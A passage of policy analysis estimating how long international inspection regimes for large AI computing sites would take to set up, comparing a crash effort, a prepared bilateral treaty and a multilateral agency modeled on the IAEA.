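A crash effort would cover about 100 sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Leaders would sign a short agreement, with lists of the sites attached, that took effect almost immediately. Thirteen six-person teams, each finishing one site a week, could complete the first round in eight weeks. Inspectors would count and seal chips, and operators might have to switch off any chips whose work nobody could check. The slowest step would be agreeing on access if both governments had prepared, or staffing the inspection teams if they hadn't.

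If both leaders want to make a gesture, they could invite inspectors to a site or two within weeks, sooner than this timeline assumes. But the process could easily take longer, because American law gives foreign inspectors no general right to enter a private data center. To meet the timeline, the companies would have to consent or Congress would have to act within weeks, and Congress took 18 months after the chemical weapons treaty. The timeline would also be too short if either side insists on including military sites from the start, or if the agreement covers clusters of a few hundred chips.

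In the prepared bilateral regime, the two governments would spend the first year or two negotiating a treaty while they passed domestic laws, built registries and held trials. The regime would cover perhaps 1,000 smaller clusters as well as the 100 large sites, and inspectors would check some of the computing. Visiting every site once would take about 11,000 inspector-days, or 11 months for 120 inspectors. Negotiation and ratification would be the main limit on speed. The extra time would also let engineers work on hardware such as a secure add-on processor that reports a chip's location, which Scher and Thiergart estimated would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

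A change of government is the main risk to this timeline. If the work began in early 2027, full coverage would come between mid-2029 and late 2030, after the next American president had taken office. President Trump canceled Biden's reporting order within hours of returning to the White House, and a new president could likewise abandon a half-finished treaty. A crisis could also interrupt the process, but governments that already had a roster, a tested questionnaire and draft access rules could switch to the crash timetable and hold a first inspection about two months later.

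A multilateral agency would need a founding text that dozens of countries accept, then enough ratifications, then a headquarters and staff. Ratification would determine when the agreement took effect, so having a roster of trained inspectors would save almost no time before then. The roster would help afterwards, because new agencies can grow slowly. According to the IAEA, its safeguards staff numbered 8 in 1957, 56 in 1969 and 282 in 1979.

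The agency could be operating years earlier if a small group of countries started it without waiting for others, or if an existing organization took on the work. It could also never be created, if the treaty required ratification by every country with a large AI industry and one of them refused. Even the slow end of the range assumes that the number of large sites stays at a few hundred or fewer. With several thousand sites, quarterly visits would require more inspectors than the IAEA and the OPCW have combined.
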